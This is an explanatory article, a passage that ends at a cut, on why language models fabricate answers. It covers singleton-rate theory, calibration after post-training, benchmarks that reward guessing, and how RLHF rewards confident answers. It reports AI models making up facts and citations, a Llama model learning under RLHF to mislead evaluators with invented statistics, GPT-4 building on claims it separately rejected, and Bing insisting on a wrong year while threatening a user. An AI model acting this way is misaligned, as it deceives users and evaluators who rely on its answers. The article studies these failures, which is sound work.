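Experiments support this for pretrained models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. The researchers asked each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. This is a more demanding test than δ. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. But they were underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned first.

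Many post-trained models were badly calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that the change happens during training on preferences between answers. The version trained further on example dialogues, with the same word-by-word penalty as in pretraining, stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained on preferences did not. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar loss of calibration in six models after instruction tuning. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but expected calibration error rose by 13.1.

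The premise therefore holds well for pretrained models but often fails for finished ones. Kalai and colleagues even want it to fail, because a model that answers "I don't know" whenever it lacks the facts gives that answer far more often than its training text does. Such a model has a large δ, but its stated confidence can still match its accuracy.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, one can estimate the error rate from the training text. The method comes from Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 15 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 15%, because 15 of the 100 recorded birds belong to a species not found among the other 99.

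Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts. Their singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples that answer a question which no other training example answers. It estimates how often the source states a fact that the training text lacks altogether. In their Theorem 3, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

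$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion examples, the last two terms take off only about half a percentage point each. With a million, the final term would take off nearly 12 points, so the result is informative only for very large collections.

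The proof relies on the fact that training gives a model no information about birthdays missing from the text. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues therefore treat each missing birthday as if it were drawn at random after training ended. The model's probabilities are fixed by then, so it can give the right date only by luck.

The 20% error rate comes from birthdays that are missing from the text. The facts that appear once only indicate how many birthdays are missing, and the model may have memorised every one of those facts. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people as often as the source mentions them. If they ask more about obscure people, the error rate could be higher.

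Including more admissions of ignorance in the training text would not solve the problem, because the bound in Theorem 3 holds for such text too. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that comes close to the bound. The model memorises every birthday it has seen. When asked about anyone else, it says "I don't know" as often as the source does for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random. A model that imitates text in this way admits ignorance where the writers did, whether or not it has learned the fact. Obituary writers, for example, know the date of birth and state it, so a model imitating an obituary also gives a date, even if it has to guess.

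Country capitals, by contrast, almost all appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no minimum for errors. In practice, models rarely get them wrong.

Kalai and Vempala argue that references to books and articles should be like capitals, because a published work usually turns up on several web pages, in the author's CV and in other people's reference lists. Yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. Most of these inventions must therefore have a cause other than the shortage of evidence that explains wrong birthdays.

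### Errors from a poor model

A model can also misjudge statements because it represents the subject badly, however much text it was trained on. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta's chatbot and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

This fact follows a simple rule, so the singleton rate has no bearing on it. It is difficult for a model because the model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out in its chain of thought and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that R1 is a better model for the task, assuming that the two models had similar training text.

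The effect is clearest in a trigram model, an older kind of program that predicts each word from the two before it. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same sentence beginning with "He", it uses only the words "out of". It can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so if both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

A neural network may mix up references because it has to fit millions of titles into parameters that also hold everything else it has learned. A database filled from the same text would not mix them up, so developers have a practical reason to let a model look references up.

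### Clean text, a fixed world and facts without pattern

The theorems set a minimum error rate that holds even when the training text is perfect. Real training text contains errors, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that these set a separate minimum, which remains even with unlimited data. Post-training can remove some of the errors that models copy from the text, such as common misconceptions.

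The assumption of clean text affects what counts as an error. Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation* that the original framework of Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as any statement the source contains, with no independent notion of truth. By that standard, a model trained on a source full of myths makes no error when it repeats one.

The framework also assumes that the world does not change, so it does not cover errors caused by outdated text, such as Bing's statement that the new *Avatar* film was not out yet.

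The assumption that facts follow no pattern is the most restrictive. Kalai and Vempala exclude what they call systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, which a model can get right without having seen them if it has learned the rule. Many other facts are partly predictable. A person's name, for example, gives some indication of when and where they were born, so a guess at the decade can be much better than chance.

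Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) apply this objection to science in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. The original framework treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which would leave a model almost no chance of discovering anything. They add a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each with a moderate chance of being true. If that chance is one half, a model that proposes these candidates can expect one discovery for every falsehood. They then trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given activity. The correct answers came from data newer than the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models found more new correct answers when more of the training facts appeared only once.

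This doesn't change the result for birthdays, since no date is a likelier birthday than the others. But it shows that going beyond the training text is not a defect in itself, because a model that never did so could not make a good scientific guess.

### Tests of the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their simplest models learned from 10,000 entries, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and predicted each item from the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated entries that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. This is half the singleton rate, but it is consistent with the bound because calibration also got worse, and the bound is lower for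 poorly calibrated models.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, text with fewer one-off facts led to fewer false statements. They also deliberately made calibration worse by repeating a small part of the training text. For T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. The repetition probably made the model more likely to produce facts it had learned well, like the model that repeats its 800 birthdays. With the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10%.

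These results support the theory under conditions designed to match it. The paper lists "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech as reviewers. They are evidently Kalai and Vempala, who developed the theory being tested.

Evidence from larger models is more indirect, because companies seldom release their training text, so outsiders can't count the singletons. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often the wording of questions and answers occurred in an open collection of 1.3 trillion tokens. They found that the counts added some information about which answers were false. They also cite earlier studies in which models did worse when the correct answer was rare in the pretraining text.

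*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports a result that seems to point the other way. When asked for the catalogue number of a medical concept, models invented numbers for rare concepts hardly more often than for common ones (a correlation of −0.04). But the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and a condition can be common in hospitals while its catalogue number appears in very few texts. The result is therefore weak evidence about the singleton rate. The theorem also does not directly apply to the models tested, because they were finished products.

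### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Some sources soon overstated what the theorem proves. OpenAI had listed the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Yet The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reported that, according to OpenAI, language models will always hallucinate. Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* cites the preprint and tells students that hallucinations are inevitable.

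Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. To show that other systems can avoid them, they describe a program with a list of questions and answers and a calculator. It could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and return "I don't know" for everything else, so it would never hallucinate. Their claim about base models is still a little too strong, since the result depends on calibration and on facts that the training text lacks.

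Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue for inevitability on different grounds in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They use the theory of computation to show that no language model can learn every function a computer can calculate, so a model that serves as a general problem solver must sometimes be wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that some errors will always remain over an infinite range of inputs, but contains a proof that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make them as improbable as one likes. Such data may be impossible to collect. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of collection, a steady fraction of the items appears only once, however large the collection grows.

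Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, examines how the computational argument changes when a system may abstain. Such a system can avoid every error, but there is a limit to how many questions it can answer. For example, in a sufficiently rich formal theory of arithmetic, no program can reliably answer "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes. This result concerns the hardest cases, and Imamura notes that it does not estimate how often real chatbots make things up.

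Das and Srivastava reach a similar trade-off from the statistical side, proving that giving up calibration is not enough for a model to avoid errors. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that produces any statement absent from its training text will almost certainly produce some false ones. If it spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false. If it concentrates that probability on a few, it cannot tell which are true. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it does not cover a model that has learned to add and gives the sum of two new numbers.

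A model can avoid fabricating facts like birthdays by giving only those it has learned and declining to answer otherwise. Pretraining does not teach it to do this, but later training could. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce the rate of fabrication to zero. He blamed its failure to do so on tests that penalise "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

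## Why tests and human approval reward guessing

The tests that Vempala blamed give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses can gain points but never lose any. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and answers "September 10". It has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, and would have had none if it had admitted that it didn't know.

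Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication survives post-training because tests reward guessing. Developers know many ways to make a model more careful, but they choose between versions largely by test scores, and a more careful version often scores lower. The people who rate answers during post-training may add to the problem if they prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

### When a guess pays

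A test can discourage guessing by taking off points for errors. Suppose it gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-L$ for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the model can expect a score of

$$p-(1-p)L$$

for answering and 0 for abstaining. Answering is the better choice when $p>(1-p)L$, which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

For a model that has a 30% chance of being right, this works out as follows:

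| Penalty for an error, $L$ | Answer only above | Expected score for answering at 30% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 | abstain |
| 3 | 75% | 0.30 − 2.10 = −1.80 | abstain |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. A small penalty can change this. At 30% confidence, abstaining is the better choice if a wrong answer loses more than 0.43 points.

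A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstaining. With $L=3$, the equivalent credit is 0.75 points. If a model is 30% sure of an answer, its expected score is 0.30 points for answering and 0.75 for declining. Neither version is new. Kalai and colleagues cite work on error penalties from 1970, and some school examinations have long taken off marks for wrong answers.

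The benefit of guessing depends on the kind of question. Blind guesses at birthdays would add only about a quarter of a point per 100 questions, but on four-option multiple-choice questions they would add 25 points. The rule also works only if the model can accurately estimate its chances of being right. A model that is 80% confident but right only half the time will answer even when the penalty for an error is 3 points, and will lose an average of one point per question.

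### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) used by four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems. On SWE-bench, a repair that doesn't work scores the same as a message saying the model couldn't fix the problem.

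The exception was WildBench, where language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, making something up may score higher than admitting ignorance. Under the grading instructions, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", gets 3 or 4 points. A fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Language models also sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which further rewards bluffing.

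Humanity's Last Exam, another of the nine, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. The error was above 70% for most models, but even a low error would not show that a model had stopped making up answers, because a well-calibrated model can still make them up if it gives them low confidence.

The survey is small and now rather old. The organisation behind one of the leaderboards also runs tests in which "I don't know" is sometimes the correct answer, but leaves them out of its main leaderboard. AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, appeared a few months after the survey.

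### A careful model with a lower score

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The grader sorts answers into correct, wrong and not attempted, but companies often publish only the share that were correct. That figure can hide differences in how often models guess.

Kalai and colleagues gave the questions to two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, first in the ordinary way and then with an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit.

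| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

OpenAI's o4-mini scored almost five points higher than GPT-5-mini on ordinary accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's figures from the launch of GPT-5 show the same pattern, with o4-mini getting 24% right and 75% wrong, and the newer model getting 22% right and 26% wrong. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. Its earlier score was lower only because it declined more questions.

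The table also roughly shows how well GPT-5-mini chose which questions to decline. When told to guess, it gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, about 6 of them correct and 56 wrong. Assuming its other answers stayed about the same, fewer than one in ten of the answers it had held back would have been right. A penalty of little more than a tenth of a point per error would have cancelled the points gained by guessing.

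### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state how the grader will score errors and abstentions. They call such a question an open rubric. For instance, a question might state that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Another might state that only correct answers count, so the model should make its best guess.

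They want developers to add these instructions to the benchmarks that already matter, because separate hallucination tests seldom appear on leaderboards. Stating the penalty also avoids an argument about its size. If a test hides the penalty, its size determines whether the best score goes to a model that often declines to answer or one that often guesses. Stating it lets the same model guess more readily on some questions than on others, depending on the penalty.

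In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They wanted to know whether a given scoring method would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against made-up answers. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer; otherwise, the model abstains.

The table gives each pair of scores without the safeguard first, then with it. A score of 1 would mean that every answer was correct.

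| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Unstated penalty of 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

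The safeguard lowered every model's ordinary accuracy. But the share of wrong answers (the first column minus the second) also fell, from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see Gemini lose ten points and might well drop the safeguard. Under an open rubric, the safeguard raised every score.

In the tests with an open rubric and no penalty, the instructions told the models never to abstain, so the safeguard could not work in its usual form. Each model instead picked the better of its two answers, and the gains of one or two points in that column come from this different procedure.

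The safeguard also raised every score when errors were penalised but the question did not mention the penalty, so penalising errors is enough to reward caution. Stating the penalty also lets a model adapt to it. Without the safeguard, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question mentioned the penalty, because the model abstained more. Claude Opus 4.5, which had declined about a third of the ordinary questions, abstained less when instructed to guess, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46.

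The models were still overconfident. When the penalty rose to 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment didn't involve training a model, so it shows which safeguards a scoring method would favour, but not whether adopting open rubrics would give a developer a model that fabricates less.

### What raters and reward models prefer

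Many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so developers also train on human preferences through RLHF. If people give lower ratings to answers that include "I'm not sure, but maybe", the reward model will learn to score those answers lower too, and the chatbot will learn to leave the phrase out.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a preference in four public collections of human comparisons and other data that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges such as "I think" or "perhaps" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The raters therefore had a slight bias against hedging but did not favour displays of certainty. The bias may partly reflect quality, because a writer who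 hedges may know less and write a worse answer.

The reward model trained on these collections had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues had it score differently phrased replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The finished chatbots only partly matched this ranking. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models used more hedges than emphatic phrases before RLHF and the reverse afterwards, even though the reward model scored plain statements highest.

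Zhou and colleagues also tested how readers respond to such phrases. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capitals, along with the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked them to choose between relying on the answer and looking it up. The participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies with "I'm certain", but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. A chatbot that has only learned not to hedge will therefore sound sure of everything.

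Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when people had rejected the answer. This test may overstate the bias in ordinary use, since answers in reward-model training data seldom include confidence scores, and a reward model might treat a high score as a good grade for the answer.

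In training experiments by Leng and colleagues, standard RLHF generally raised accuracy but made the models' stated confidence less well calibrated. They then corrected the reward model so that it preferred high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. With one Llama model, this reduced the calibration error on school maths problems by 6.44 percentage points and slightly improved accuracy. The reward model was therefore probably one cause of the chatbot's overconfidence.

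### When raters can't check the answer

More worryingly, training on approval may teach a model to make its wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this for a small Llama 2 model that answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

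After RLHF, people approved of the answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one based on general preferences. The model had invented evidence before RLHF too, but afterward its inventions were more persuasive. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

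In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code. It cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it could reward only plausible arguments, not correct answers.

When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and supplied the whole story, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correct answers. They repeated only one of the three original setups and did not rerun the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Still, their result means that Wen and colleagues' figures are not a good estimate of what ordinary RLHF does.

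The two experiments suggest that approval is likely to encourage fabrication when the judge can't check the answer. A judge that has the story can reward the truth, but one without it has to go by how the answer sounds. A rater with a few minutes to assess a claim about an obscure person is closer to the judge without the story, unless the developer provides sources and time to use them.

### What post-training does to calibration

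OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contained an early sign of the problem. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained model assigned to its answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. The match was much worse after post-training.

Part of the reason is that rewarding correct answers encourages different probabilities than pretraining does. Suppose that, on the evidence a model has, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. In pretraining, the model does best by giving them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If it then picks its answers with those probabilities, it will be right 52% of the time ($0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4$), compared with 60% if it always picks the first answer. A reward of one point per correct answer therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100%, which improves accuracy but worsens calibration.

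In this example the model makes fewer errors than before, but it now gives the same answer every time. Previously, a program could ask the same question ten times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning that they might be wrong. If "I don't know" earns no reward either, training pushes its probability towards zero as well. According to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), it is a known result that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards worsens calibration and increases hallucination.

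Like the comparison of Mistral models, newer measurements suggest that training on preferences contributes to overconfidence. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examined successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the gap by which confidence exceeded accuracy was 9.3 percentage points larger after training on preferences than after training on example answers alone. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that formatting the question as a conversation, with markers that separate the user's turn from the chatbot's, added 2.74 points to the calibration error, on top of the larger increase from instruction tuning.

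Post-training does not necessarily destroy the information behind a model's probabilities. Moon notes that in Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 work, models trained by RLHF looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a single number, the temperature, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. If that one adjustment can correct most of the miscalibration, the model must still have been giving its better answers higher probabilities than its worse ones.

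Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found a more complicated pattern in models that reason before answering. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same maths problems. The first imitated a larger model's correct solutions. The second learned by reinforcement, with a reward for correct final answers. The third wrote its own solutions while the larger model guided it token by token, a method called on-policy distillation.

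They measured confidence by how strongly the model's probabilities favoured a few next tokens. Before the model began to reason, they checked whether confidence was higher on problems it could solve. Afterwards, they took many solutions to each problem and compared a vote among all the solutions with a vote among the most confident tenth.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Correct by a vote of all solutions | Correct by a vote of the most confident tenth |
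|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before starting a problem, the version trained by reinforcement learning was usually more confident on problems it would fail. Its AUROC was 0.32, which is worse than chance. After it had written out its solutions, its confidence was more useful than any other version's. The distilled version had the most useful confidence at the start, but towards the end of its reasoning it was more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones.

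So a developer who wants such a model to abstain has to know at what point its confidence is informative. Li and colleagues tested one small model, only on mathematics, and two of their four test sets have just 30 problems each. Their starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment does not measure the loss of calibration between pretraining and the first finished chatbot.

### How much the incentives explain

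*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a reply to OpenAI's account, objects that incentives affect only the form hallucination takes. It attributes the cause to the models' design and concludes that no change of incentives will be enough. Kalai and colleagues would agree that fabrication doesn't begin with scoring, since their own theorems trace it to pretraining. But the claim that incentives affect only the form of hallucination is hard to reconcile with the results for GPT-5-mini. One added instruction raised its share of wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%, with no change to its design. A model's design may explain why it lacks a good answer, but whether it answers anyway depends heavily on what its training and instructions reward.

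Public leaderboards are a less certain cause of guessing. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimise for benchmark scores throughout development, but they do not measure how much this matters. Their evidence is mainly that companies publish these scores when they release a model. OpenAI evidently considered more than accuracy, since it released GPT-5-mini even though the older o4-mini was more accurate on SimpleQA.

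The same scoring can also be part of training. When a company rewards a model for correct answers and treats abstentions as failures, the model learns to guess even if nobody publishes a ranking. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that developers optimise what they measure, and that they usually don't measure calibration. If this is right, new leaderboards will help only to the extent that companies also change what they reward in training.

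Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness of open rubrics, which is that people rarely tell a chatbot how much harm a wrong answer would do. A made-up meaning for an abbreviation may do little harm, but a made-up weight limit for a lift could be dangerous. In its published guidelines for its models, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't say how far apart they are. A model could do well on questions with a stated penalty and still guess too much in ordinary conversation, where it has to estimate the stakes itself.

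Each company has to choose a default level of caution. On the ordinary SimpleQA questions, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about 33% and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%. Companies also train their models to make fewer factual errors, yet hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models in late 2026. These companies compete on many of the same benchmarks, so the benchmarks alone can't explain such large differences, though they do explain why caution puts a model at a disadvantage. How much of that disadvantage a company accepts also depends on what it thinks users want. At Microsoft in 2023, Parakhin thought a chatbot that kept saying "I don't know" would bore them.

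## Why a chatbot defends a wrong answer

A model that declined to answer whenever it was unsure would make up far less, but it could still respond badly when a user corrects it. Fabrication usually starts with missing information, though in the *Avatar* conversation Bing had the information it needed. It gave the date as 12 February 2023, soon withdrew that, and then stated in six replies in a row that the year was 2022. Missing information may explain why Bing first wrote that the film was not out yet, but not why it withdrew a correct date and kept repeating a wrong one.

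### The change of year

When the user pointed out that its dates were inconsistent, Bing accepted the logic and admitted a mistake, but it retracted the correct year and kept the false claim that the film was not out.

Bing could also admit a mistake. In another conversation that Willison reprinted, it claimed to remember an earlier chat with the user and displayed an empty box as the record. When the user pointed out that the box was empty, Bing agreed at once and suggested that there was a problem with its memory.

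### One error leads to others

A model chooses each token to fit the text already in its context, including text it wrote itself. After the model makes a false statement, a likely continuation is one that supports it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, and it always was. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. The third listed twelve flights and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. The two models they tested nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. These questions take more steps than a model can do while producing a single token, so the first word was often wrong,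 and the explanation then had to support it.

For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745. (That product is actually 9,685.) When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 said no. They checked the false claims behind all the wrong answers in this way:

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims it later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it later rejected |
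|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 64.1% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |

(For ChatGPT and the senators, Zhang and colleagues print 68.6%, but their own counts, 98 out of 153, give 64.1%.)

On average, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false claims when researchers presented them separately, and ChatGPT rejected about two thirds. The models therefore often had the knowledge to avoid these claims but made them anyway. The figures may be somewhat too high, because every claim the researchers checked was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have seemed to recognise its mistakes. ChatGPT clearly had no such tendency with the prime numbers, where it accepted most of its false factors a second time, so those errors look more like ignorance than snowballing.

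When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the average error rates fell to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. But errors could still snowball within the steps. GPT-4 gave 58 wrong answers in this test, and 55 of them contained a false claim that it rejected when asked about the claim separately. Making the choice of tokens more random hardly helped.

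Both models are long out of date, and today's reasoning models work through a problem before answering, so they should get these particular questions wrong less often. But the underlying effect isn't limited to these models or questions. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes it to associations between pieces of text. A mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely to follow, and repeating a wrong answer several times makes it more likely to appear again. In later experiments by Simhi and colleagues, harmless introductory text led models to miss questions they could otherwise answer, which also shows how strongly context can affect an answer.

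The flight questions resemble Bing's case most closely. The full list of flights was in the prompt, and the models still claimed flights that were not on it, just as Bing contradicted a date in its own context. Snowballing is also a plausible reason why Bing withdrew the date. It had said the film was unreleased before anyone asked about the date, and it had already defended that claim once. After Bing switched to 2022, each reply repeated that year, which added another statement for the next one to be consistent with.

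The experiments don't cover the rest of the conversation, because nobody in them tells the model that it is wrong. A user's objections are also part of the context, so a model that only produced text consistent with its context could just as easily have agreed with the user.

### Old text and the current date

Nearly everything Bing had learned about *The Way of Water* in pretraining described it as an upcoming film. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* treats outdated text as another source of wrong associations. Those associations competed with the date in Bing's context to influence its answer.

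In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in the web app but insisted in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, that it was May 2024. Another user explained that the web app gives the model tools, such as search, for finding the date. If so, the model falls back on its training text when it has no other source for the date. A third user argued with the model until it accepted the evidence from 2025, but only by concluding that it was still April 2024 and that the user was sending information from the future.

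Bing already had the date, so old training text can't fully explain its error. Most of that text ended in September 2021, so a model that relied on it for the current date would more naturally have given the year as 2021. The other explanation fits 2022 better, since that was the smallest change to the date that put the film's release in the future.

Bing could also have taken the year from its instructions. A longer leaked copy of them ends with a sample conversation dated 30 October 2022, about six weeks before the film opened. If that sample was in Bing's context on 12 February, the context contained two different years. But Bing gave the real day and month, so the sample could have supplied at most the year.

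### Continuing a quarrel

The human writing used to train a model contains many arguments, and people in arguments tend to defend what they have said. Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft gave a similar explanation on Twitter, writing that in long conversations Bing mixed up who had said what and then continued the pattern: "someone is arguing, most likely it will continue." Rude or strange messages could even lead it to predict the user's next message instead of replying.

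Some of the *Avatar* conversation fits this. When the user wrote "you are wrong trust me on this one", Bing's next reply included "Trust me on this one." Bing also wrote that the user was not listening, a complaint that would have made more sense coming from the user. But it never mixed up the two speakers, and throughout the conversation it called itself Bing and attributed the claim about 2023 to the user.

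Microsoft officially blamed long sessions and the user's tone, but these can't explain why Bing changed its answer about the year so early in the conversation. Copying the user may have contributed to the later replies, as the repeated phrase suggests, but Bing became far ruder than the user was.

Readers of *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* suggested several other sources for the tone. One thought the developers had trained Bing to play a character and had chosen its personality badly. Another wondered whether training it to use emojis constantly had made it write like people who do. A third pointed to the instructions about users who try to manipulate the chatbot. Bing did accuse the user of having "tried to deceive me, confuse me, and annoy me". But the instructions did not call for hostility. According to the longer leaked copy, Sydney was supposed to "disengage gracefully"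 from hostile users, whereas Bing threatened to end the conversation unless the user chose one of its three options.

These suggestions all concern how Bing argued and don't explain why it was wrong about the year. A friendlier chatbot might have insisted on 2022 just as firmly.

### Gwern's hypothesis

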